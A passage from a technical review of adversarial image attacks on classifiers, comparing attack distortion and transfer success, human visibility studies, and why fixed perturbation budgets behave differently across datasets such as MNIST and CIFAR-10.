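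PGD also took larger steps (2 grey levels instead of 1.6), which probably enlarged its perturbations. With equal steps, the gap between the two attacks might have been wider.

The shares are approximate because an average of PSNRs does not correspond to the average squared error. For example, two images with shares of 20% and 80% have PSNRs of 31.0 and 25.0 dB. Their average PSNR of 28.0 dB converts to a share of 40%, but their average share is 50%. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values, which keep very dark and very bright pixels from moving the full distance in both directions.

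A white-box attack needs far less distortion than a transfer attack. In *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), ordinary PGD with a budget of 2/255 fooled ResNet-50 on every image in ten steps, at a PSNR of 43.7 dB. MI-FGSM's squared error at 16/255 is about 48 times as large. The paper's improved version of PGD starts with very short steps and stops as soon as the attack succeeds. It also fooled ResNet-50 on every image, and it changed no value by more than one grey level. Its PSNR of 52.9 dB implies that only about a third of the values changed. Almost all the distortion in a transfer attack at 16/255 therefore goes toward fooling unseen models.

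### Comparing attacks at the same budget

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD at 16/255. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks all classified correctly. They measured PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, colour difference and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID).

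PGD had the least distortion on four of the five measures. RFA did better on the fifth, SSIM. It uses an adversarially trained surrogate and produces smooth perturbations that preserve more of the image's structure. The worst results came mostly from generative attacks, which train a network to output a perturbation in a single pass. One of these, CDA, fooled Inception-v3 on 97.8% of images, but its PSNR of 24.2 dB was almost at the floor.

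Zhao and colleagues concluded that improving an attack's transfer reduces image quality, and that a shared L∞ budget does not make a comparison fair. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, scored almost as well as PGD on every image-quality measure except FID and transferred much more often. The table gives success rates for DI, PGD and MI-FGSM, with results at 8/255 where they are useful for comparison.

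| Attack and budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.175 |
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 24.9 | 0.290 |
| MI-FGSM, 8/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 17.3% | 32.1 | 0.104 |
| DI, 16/255 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 28.0 | 0.176 |
| DI, 8/255 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 33.4 | 0.062 |

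The three momentum attacks had an LPIPS of 0.29 to 0.30. The five attacks that alter the input before computing gradients, which ran without momentum, had an LPIPS of 0.176 to 0.200. Most of these five also transferred better than MI-FGSM, so the extra distortion seems to come from momentum rather than from better transfer. However, the number of steps also differed, since the momentum attacks ran for ten steps and the others for 50.

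Dai and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.296 for DIM, the form of DI that usually includes momentum. That is close to their 0.289 for MI-FGSM and far above the 0.176 for DI alone. The difference again suggests that momentum increases the distortion, although the two teams used different images.

The PSNR for MI-FGSM at 16/255 looks unreliable. When the budget fell from 16/255 to 8/255, PSNR rose by 7.3 dB for MI-FGSM but by 4.9 to 6.3 dB for every other attack, close to the 6 dB that halving a perturbation would give. The MI-FGSM figure at 16/255 also corresponds to 83% of the largest possible squared change, compared with 52% in the tests by Dai and colleagues. The two MI-FGSM runs may have used different step sizes. The two teams' LPIPS figures, 0.290 and 0.289, agree much better.

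Attacks with the same budget also leave recognisable patterns, which may identify the attack even if a person notices nothing wrong with the image. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which attack had produced an image, with 24 possible answers. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. It identified generative attacks perfectly but often confused the attacks that alter the input. The wrong labels alone also gave some information, because some attacks push many images towards the same class. For example, the target model classified almost all CDA images as "harp".

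### Success and distortion across attacks

Dai and colleagues tested seven attacks at 16/255, two of which use the shrinking steps that Tao and colleagues developed for MI-FGSM. MEF, like OPS, computes gradients at many points around the image. GRA is another recent gradient-based attack. The shares in the table come from the PSNR formula above.

| Attack | Success rate | PSNR (dB) | Share of largest squared change | LPIPS | FID |
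|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 28.61 | 35% | 0.155 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 26.92 | 52% | 0.289 | 59.9 |
| MI-FGSM, shrinking steps | 46.66% | 25.57 | 70% | 0.343 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.05% | 26.89 | 52% | 0.296 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.69% | 26.62 | 55% | 0.262 | 97.5 |
| MEF, shrinking steps | 81.16% | 28.10 | 39% | 0.214 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.10% | 26.18 | 61% | 0.293 | 143.2 |

These success rates are averages over eight models, including the surrogate, so they overstate how well weak attacks transfer. If the attacks fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, the averages over the seven unseen models were about 22% for PGD, 35% for MI-FGSM and 71% for GRA.

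PGD again distorts images least on all three measures, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. But among the other six attacks, distortion does not rise with success. GRA succeeded far more often than MI-FGSM and had a lower LPIPS, though its PSNR was slightly worse. MEF with shrinking steps succeeded almost twice as often as MI-FGSM and was better on PSNR, LPIPS and four of the other seven measures the researchers used. For attacks without a pixel budget, *SCOOTER* likewise found no consistent link in most cases between how natural people rated an image and how many models it fooled.

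Tao and colleagues reported that adding shrinking steps to MI-FGSM raised its success rate by 3.8 points. It also raised the squared change from about 52% to 70% of the maximum, so at least part of the gain may come from larger perturbations.

FID is the exception, since it rises in the same order as attack success. This is only weak evidence that the more successful attacks look worse, because FID compares features computed by Inception-v3, which was also one of the target models. An attack that changes Inception-v3's prediction must usually change those features too, so FID partly measures attack success.

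### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

At a fixed budget, one attack may both distort images more and succeed more often, so the comparison doesn't separate the two differences. A matched-success comparison adjusts each attack's budget until the attacks succeed equally often, then compares their distortion. Dai and colleagues ran five of their seven attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against eight quality measures. DIM, OPS and MEF with shrinking steps matched PGD's 32% success rate at budgets much smaller than 16/255, and with less distortion than PGD. The researchers concluded that PGD appears to distort images little in fixed-budget tests because it is a weak attack.

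MEF with shrinking steps reached 50% success at a budget of 6/255, where any perturbation has a PSNR of at least 32.6 dB. PGD succeeded less often at 16/255 and had a lower PSNR of 28.61 dB. MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 to reach 50% success, and its PSNR was already down to 26.92 dB at 16/255.

The fixed-budget data from Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion for DI. At 8/255, DI matched or beat PGD at 16/255 against all the convolutional targets and was within half a point of it against ViT-B/16. Its LPIPS was 0.062, about a third of PGD's 0.175, and its PSNR was 5.3 dB higher. Averaged over the four targets, DI at 8/255 and MI-FGSM at 16/255 both succeeded about 63% of the time, but DI's LPIPS was less than a quarter of MI-FGSM's. MI-FGSM was about ten points better than DI against Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, but worse against the other two targets.

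MI-FGSM itself has no such clear advantage over PGD. At 8/255 it succeeded less often than PGD at 16/255 against every target, so it needs a budget somewhere between the two. Interpolating between its results at 8/255 and 16/255 gives the following rough estimates:

| Target | MI-FGSM budget that matches PGD at 16/255 | MI-FGSM's LPIPS at that budget | PGD's LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 13/255 | 0.23 | 0.175 |
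| VGG-19 | 14/255 | 0.23 | 0.175 |
| Inception-v3 | 10/255 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10/255 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

By this estimate, momentum reduces the distortion needed against the two harder-to-fool targets and increases it against the two easier ones. Dai and colleagues plotted MI-FGSM only alongside their own modified version of it, so their results do not settle whether momentum reduces distortion. Their general claim that stronger attacks are less visible at the same success rate is well supported for attacks much stronger than PGD, but not for momentum alone.

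Comparing attacks at a fixed budget is suitable for testing a defence that is claimed to resist any perturbation up to that size. Comparing them at equal success rates is better for measuring how visible an attack must be to work, but the result depends on which targets the researcher includes in the success rate.

### Penalising pixels at the limit

If much of the visible damage comes from pixels pushed all the way to the limit, an attack might look cleaner if it moved fewer of them that far. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for this purpose. Their method, ST, solves

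minimise −J(x + δ, y) + λ‖δ‖∞ subject to the usual budget

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A direct solution is awkward because the penalty depends only on the largest change. They therefore introduce a second set of values, v, with one entry for each pixel value, and update it alongside the perturbation:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · uₜ − α · vₜ)

vₜ₊₁ = Π₁(vₜ + β · (2δₜ₊₁ − δₜ))

In the first line, uₜ is the direction from the original attack, such as MI-FGSM's running sum, and vₜ pulls the pixels back towards their original values. The second line increases the pull on pixels that have moved far or are still moving outwards. The projection Π₁ then limits the total pull to λ. It reduces the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a limit of 3, for example, entries of 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The pixels that have moved farthest are pulled back the most, and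 some pixels are not pulled back at all.

The penalty cut MI-FGSM's LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 at the same budget of 16/255, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.86% to 44.19%. PSNR rose from 26.92 to 29.48 dB, so the mean squared change fell from about 52% to 29% of the maximum the budget allows.

The largest change nevertheless stayed at 16 grey levels. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, whereas the quality measures depend on all the pixel values. If 100 values each change by 16 and 99 of those changes are then reduced to 8, the L∞ norm is still 16, but the squared error falls by 74% and PSNR rises from 24.05 to 29.9 dB. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty works this way, by leaving fewer pixels at the limit. The higher PSNR confirms that the typical change became smaller, but it does not show which pixels changed less.

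A smaller budget would also have reduced the distortion. If MI-FGSM kept using the same share of its budget, it would need a budget of about 12/255 to reach 29.48 dB, and its success rate would fall below the 42.86% it had at 16/255. The penalised version achieved 44.19%. The researchers compared smaller budgets with the penalty over a range of settings and found that the penalty consistently gave the better combination of success and image quality.

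The penalised MI-FGSM had a higher PSNR than PGD, 29.48 dB against 28.61 dB, but also a higher LPIPS, 0.198 against 0.155. Its changes were smaller on average but altered AlexNet's features more, so momentum's effect on LPIPS must depend on the pattern of the changes as well as their squared error.

The penalty improved LPIPS for all seven attacks, by 17% on average. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose λ for each attack using the same 1,000 images they reported results on. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the average improvement across three attacks was only 7%. As written, the update also uses the running sum instead of its sign, so pixels with small sums move less even without a penalty. A run with λ set to zero would show how much this contributes. Quality improved as λ rose from small to moderate values, so the penalty itself appears to have an effect.

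Dai and colleagues also compared penalised attacks with three that other researchers designed to be hard to see. PS Attack uses a map of how much change people can notice in each part of the image, CAME concentrates the changes in regions that matter to the classifier, and TESSER smooths the perturbation. At a success rate of about 63%, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, these three attacks had LPIPS values of 0.320, 0.156 and 0.162 respectively, compared with 0.113 for penalised MEF with shrinking steps and 0.042 for penalised OPS. The penalty had only a small effect with this surrogate, so most of OPS's advantage probably comes from its strong transfer, which lets it reach 63% with a small budget.

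## What human viewers notice

The visibility threshold is the smallest perturbation budget at which people notice that an attack has altered an image. The label-change threshold, which is usually higher, is the smallest budget at which they see a different object in the image and would label it differently. Above the label-change threshold, a classifier that changes its prediction may be right to do so. Both thresholds vary with the image, the pattern of the perturbation and the viewing conditions.

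### Most attacks are visible at 8/255

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 attacks on six datasets and asked computer science students to spot the altered images. Half of the attacks were backdoor attacks, which train a classifier to respond to a trigger and then add that trigger to images. The other half included FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, all with a budget of 8/255. The students made 30,369 judgements in three experiments, which differed in what the students could compare each image with.

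| What the students saw | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alongside | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three unaltered images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Attacks that add gradient-based noise, such as the FGSM family, were less visible than the average attack. The students still flagged 62.0% of these images when shown the original alongside and 49.4% when shown the sample images.

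Liu and colleagues conclude that people catch more attacks with no reference than with sample images. But detections were only 6 points higher in the experiment with no reference, while false alarms were 11 points higher, so the students had become more suspicious rather than better at telling altered images from unaltered ones.

The researchers also compared the detection rates with 24 image measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. When the students could see the original alongside, 11 of the measures correlated strongly with detection (a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value). None did in the other two experiments, which makes sense because most of the measures compare an image with its original, and the students could no longer see the original.

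The measures also gave similar results on all six datasets, although the students found noise harder to see in ImageNet photographs than in synthetic digits on plain backgrounds. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to image content, since noise stands out against a blue sky or a white wall. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) used the same effect to design an attack that places the perturbation in visually complex regions. A user study confirmed that people found it harder to notice there.

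Display size may explain part of the difference between datasets. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their original size and shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 × 200 pixels. Enlarging an image makes its noise coarser, while shrinking it averages some of the noise away.

### Smaller and larger budgets

Finding the budget at which people start to notice perturbations requires testing several budgets. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Each of 330 online participants judged 50 images, consisting of ten photographs shown unaltered and at each budget. Participants nearly always missed the smallest perturbations, but they flagged most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

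Four in five of the images were altered, so a participant who flagged every image would have been right 80% of the time. The low detection rate at 1/255 shows that participants did not do this. But they had some advantages over an ordinary viewer, because the researchers had shown them an example at 8/255 and the set included the original of each photograph.

An attacker with access to an undefended network can stay well below this threshold. On the same bird dataset, Redgrave and Czajka used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that includes two versions of Auto-PGD. A budget of 1/255 reduced a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was only 34.6% accurate on unaltered images, but its accuracy didn't fall below 5% until the budget reached 8/255. Adversarial training can therefore help even when it fails to stop an attack, because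 it forces the attacker to make visible changes.

Two studies of attacks on other kinds of model found lower detection rates. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes perturbations that stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered photograph beside its original and said which one was perturbed, or that the two were the same. They were at chance level at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

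*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested attacks on models that process both images and text. Viewers who knew that some images were perturbed flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Detection rates at 8/255 range from about a quarter to over four fifths across these experiments, which used different attacks, images and questions.

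The 2026 study also compared four attacks at 16/255. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, but about 30% of those from each of the two least visible attacks. The attacks can be ranked by these figures, but the figures are not ordinary detection rates, because all 40 images were altered and each participant had to pick exactly 20. The four rates therefore had to average 50%.

Some researchers now avoid calling a perturbation imperceptible based on its budget or image measurements. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations of 8/255 to 32/255 imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low. *SCOOTER* uses human ratings and counts an attack as imperceptible if it falls within a margin of ±0.2. A fixed margin matters because a small study may miss a difference that a larger one would find.

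### Does momentum make an attack easier to see?

Liu and colleagues showed students images from MI-FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, but they discuss the results for these attacks as one group. Their measurements still suggest that people should notice MI-FGSM more often than I-FGSM at the same budget. At 8/255, the mean squared change per value was 45 for MI-FGSM and 35 for both I-FGSM and PGD, out of a possible 64. Among the noise attacks, when students had sample images to refer to, detection had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the L2 norm but only 0.05 with the L∞ norm.

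This difference is predicted and has not been measured. The noise attacks had mean squared changes from about 4 to 121, so a strong correlation across all of them does not guarantee the order of two attacks of similar strength. The newer studies of birds, faces and vision-language models do not isolate momentum either, because they vary the budget or compare whole attack methods.

A direct test would show people the same photographs attacked with and without momentum at the same budget. A second round could instead match the two attacks' success rates against unseen models. Images made with MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, might look worse in the first round but no worse in the second, at least against targets where momentum greatly improves transfer.

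### Influence without a change of label

A perturbation can also affect people's choices without changing what they think the image shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used I-FGSM on a group of networks to push photographs towards chosen classes. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, each pushed towards a different class. They had unlimited time to decide which version looked more like, say, a cat.

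At a budget of 2/255, participants chose the version pushed towards the named class on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images chose that version on 85.3%. The human bias grew as the budget rose to 16/255. The researchers asked about both classes for the same pairs, and the answers changed with the question, so participants can't simply have been picking the more distorted image.

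People made relatively few errors when labelling single images at a perturbation budget of 16/255. For most photographs, these attacks therefore need a budget above 16/255 to change the label a person gives, even though 2/255 is enough to influence a forced choice.

An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, and it varied widely between participants. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the available answers, agreement fell almost to chance. They suggested that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The paired design used by Veerabadran and colleagues rules out some of these explanations, but their effect of two percentage points is also close to chance, and they needed almost 400 participants to establish it.

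### Viewing time, magnification and the original

Veerabadran and colleagues also flashed images for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a high-contrast pattern that cut off further viewing. Participants chose between the true class and the attack's target class. To separate the attack's effect from that of ordinary noise, the researchers made control images with the same perturbation turned upside down. At a budget of 32/255, the real attack raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

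Part of that effect may come from the perturbation hiding important details. With unlimited time, people still confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of control images. Longer viewing does not remove the effect entirely, but errors on briefly flashed images are poor evidence of what people would see in normal use.

Most viewer studies let people set their own pace. In the study by Liu and colleagues, students saw each image beside the original, and the median student spent 91 seconds on 20 pairs, or less than five seconds on each. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which every participant used the same 27-inch monitor, saw each image for two seconds and then had ten seconds to rate it. Such a test makes attacks easier to compare, but people who looked for longer might notice more.

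Magnification matters most for small images. In the flash experiment, a photograph 256 pixels wide measured about 15 centimetres on the screen, so each pixel was 0.6 millimetres wide. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to the same width would have pixels nearly 5 millimetres wide, and the same budget would produce a coarse pattern of blocks instead of fine grain. Online viewers also use different screens at different distances, so a pixel budget alone does not determine how large the pattern appears.

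Showing viewers the original image helps them most when the altered image still looks plausible. Liu and colleagues found this with one of the backdoor attacks they tested, which applies an Instagram colour filter. Students flagged 98.6% of the filtered images when the original was alongside, but only 33% to 39% when it wasn't. The drop was much smaller for gradient-based noise, because people can recognise noise without seeing the original.

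The choice of participants can matter as much as the display. Liu and colleagues first tried recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the answers were almost random. The workers reported a difference in about half of both the identical pairs and the completely different pairs. Without these control pairs, researchers could easily mistake careless answers for evidence that an attack is invisible.

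### The same norm can hide very different changes

Researchers study label changes by asking people what an image shows, not whether it looks altered. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports a study of this kind with 399 participants. Separate groups labelled unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, and images altered to fool people too. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made both kinds of altered image with similar gradient-based attacks, but raised structural similarity to the original for images meant to fool only the network and lowered it for images meant to fool people too. The table gives the share of correct labels.

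| Dataset and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool only a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |

In each row, the two kinds of altered image are equally or almost equally far from the originals, but people interpret them very differently. A norm adds up or compares the sizes of the changes, regardless of where they fall. On MNIST, changing a few well-chosen pixels can turn one digit into another, while the same number of changed pixels scattered elsewhere look like specks.

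The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were large. An L∞ norm of 0.1 is a maximum change of 25.5 grey levels per value, about three times 8/255, and an L2 norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 grey levels per value. The experiment therefore shows that limiting a perturbation's norm does not always preserve the image's label, but it does not show this for a limit of 8/255.

A limit on the norm can also rule out changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues show pictures of a dog and a horse that each look almost the same after a slight shift and rotation, although at least one pixel value changes by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. So a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

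### Digits that people relabel

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) argues for the L∞ norm. An MNIST digit can be closer in L2 distance to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. In the paper's examples, the L∞ distance between digits of different classes is close to the maximum of 1, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 seems to keep the classes well separated.

That argument compares digits already in the dataset, but an attacker can make new ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the budget that would make people see a different digit. Their program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original digit to resemble it as much as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits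 by hand. These attacks use no gradients from a classifier, so they test which changes a budget permits, not which ones PGD or MI-FGSM would usually produce.

Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, as in the group's earlier *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label.

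| Budget | Method | Digits that people relabelled | Highest robust accuracy for a classifier that agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% | 79% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% | 74% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% | 63% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% | 12% |

The last column follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which a model still predicts the original label under attack. If people give a different label to a share q of the attacked images, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most 1 − q.

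A classifier can still exceed this ceiling by keeping labels that people would change. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of digits under any change of up to 0.4. Within the same budget, the program altered digits so that people relabeled 37% of them. At least 87 + 37 − 100 = 24% of all digits must therefore fall in both groups, and the model is guaranteed to disagree with people on the altered versions of those digits.

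In the experiment, the model kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, but its label matched people's on only about 60% of them and on 12% of the hand-altered digits. Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, a normally trained network gave the new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it on none. The samples were small, but the mechanism is clear. Training a model to ignore every change within a budget also trains it to ignore changes that lead people to relabel the image.

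Photographs are harder to test this way because comparing pixels rarely finds a convincing way to turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect.

### CIFAR-10 and the limit on robust accuracy

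At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, some attacks already produce images that people misclassify. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack against an adversarially trained network that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network got wrong.

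The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately fitted curves to the training results of many networks, which predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. They took the match as support for a real limit.

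The attack accounts for only about 6 of the missing 9.5 points. People's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion, they must have misclassified between 11% and 15% of the unaltered images, which is 3 or 4 points of the whole test set. Many of the images that a robust network misclassifies are evidently hard to recognise even before the attack.

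Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest were ambiguous.

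Bartoldson and colleagues note that in earlier research, images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when viewing time was short. Images made to fool adversarially trained networks can mislead people even when they have plenty of time. Adversarial training makes a network insensitive to many small patterns that people also ignore, so an attack on such a network has to change features that people use.

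The 90.46% figure is an estimate, not a firm ceiling for every model. It is based on the judgments of three raters who knew the purpose of the experiment, and AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not people. An attack designed to mislead people could make more images invalid at the same budget and so lower the ceiling, while clearer original images would raise it.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images before scoring. This raises robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% for their network, and from an estimated 90.46% to 96.46% for people. But the 727 images became invalid when an attack on this network altered them. An attack on another network would alter the same originals differently, so people would have to check the new images before anyone could compare the two models fairly.

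## Why one budget gives different results on different datasets

An attack with a budget of 8/255 defeats almost any ordinary network trained on small colour photographs, but ordinary networks trained on MNIST digits withstand most attacks with three times that budget. The pixel values, the number of classes and the training method all contribute to such differences. Some reported differences arise because researchers scale their images and count successes in different ways.

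### Where the customary budgets come from

| Use | Customary budget | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained networks | 4/255 | 4 |
| ImageNet, transfer attacks | 16/255 | 16 |

Mądry and colleagues used the first two budgets in 2017, and most later work on those datasets has kept them. The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but it lowers accuracy less. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarially trained networks keep 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at these budgets. Without an attack, the best accuracies on the two datasets differ by at most three percentage points.

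Kurakin and colleagues set an upper limit of 16/255 on the budget in 2016, and Dong and colleagues adopted it for MI-FGSM. Transfer attacks also need a larger budget than white-box attacks.

Researchers who adversarially train networks on ImageNet usually test them at a budget of 4/255. One likely reason is that attacks with larger budgets defeat most current defences, which makes it hard to tell good defences from bad ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, doubling the budget to 8/255 more than doubled the attack success rate.

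Not everyone follows these conventional budgets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used 0.1 on MNIST but only 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels, on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog and cat. Their adversarially trained networks kept 82.3% accuracy under attack on Restricted ImageNet and 43.5% on CIFAR-10, where the budget was six times as large.

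### One attack on several datasets

A fair comparison of datasets uses the same network, attack and budget. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on several datasets and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs. PathMNIST consists of colour microscope images of colorectal tissue, not digits as its name might suggest.

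| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Ordinary training: accuracy before and after attack | Adversarial training: accuracy before and after attack | Share of accuracy lost with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 92.9%, 0.0% | 83.8%, 46.9% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 73.9%, 0.0% | 58.7%, 25.0% | 57% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 61.8%, 0.0% | 48.6%, 19.1% | 61% |
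| PathMNIST | 28 × 28 | 9 | 88.2%, 0.8% | 83.5%, 47.5% | 43% |

With ordinary training, the datasets look equally vulnerable because a budget of 8/255 is far more than the attack needs. Differences appear only when the networks have some defence, which in the table is adversarial training with two-step PGD. Part of the gap still comes from mistakes the networks already make on clean images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet differ by 28 points in accuracy under attack but by only 17 points in the share of clean accuracy lost to the attack.

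Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger residual network, WRN-40-10, also using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. After adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell under attack from 91.7% to 54.2% on SVHN, a relative loss of 41%, and from 83.5% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10, a relative loss of 48%.

MNIST is the exception among these datasets. At a budget of 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, a small convolutional network with ordinary training still classified 59.8% of the digits correctly, and a larger one classified 86.0%. Because the two undefended networks differed by 26 points, neither figure should be treated as a property of the dataset.

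### Distances between classes

If two images of different classes lie very close together, no classifier can label both correctly and also resist small changes to them. Yang and colleagues looked for such pairs by searching, for each image, for the nearest training image of another class in the L∞ norm. They left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The table shows the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

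| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
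| Restricted ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.016, or 0.063 for transfer |

An accurate classifier can also be robust if the budget is less than half the distance between classes. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An attack that moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. In every row, the customary budget is smaller than half the distance, so such a classifier could exist for these images.

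On MNIST, the margin is small because the proof covers a budget of 0.3 but not 0.4. The proof also applies to every image that could belong to a class, while the measurements include only the images in the dataset. Collecting more images can reduce the measured distance between classes but cannot increase it. An attacker can also create new images, including digits that people label differently after a change within a budget of 0.3.

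Yang and colleagues also showed that standard architectures can represent a robust classifier. When they trained networks on the test images, accuracy under PGD reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had not seen the test images, classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The classes are therefore far enough apart for robust classification, but the network's robustness doesn't carry over well to new images.

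Distance between classes does not predict which dataset is easier to defend. The smallest distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is more than twice that in SVHN, but the attack was more effective on CIFAR-10 with the same network and budget.

Another experiment suggests why. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the average distance to the nearest image with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet gave similar results. Two photographs of cats are thus about as far apart in the L∞ norm as a cat and a truck, because the norm measures only the largest difference at any pixel. The smallest distances did shrink, from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but those depend on a few unusually similar pairs. The averages depend mostly on how varied the images are and only slightly on how distinct the classes look.

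### Pixels that are nearly black or white

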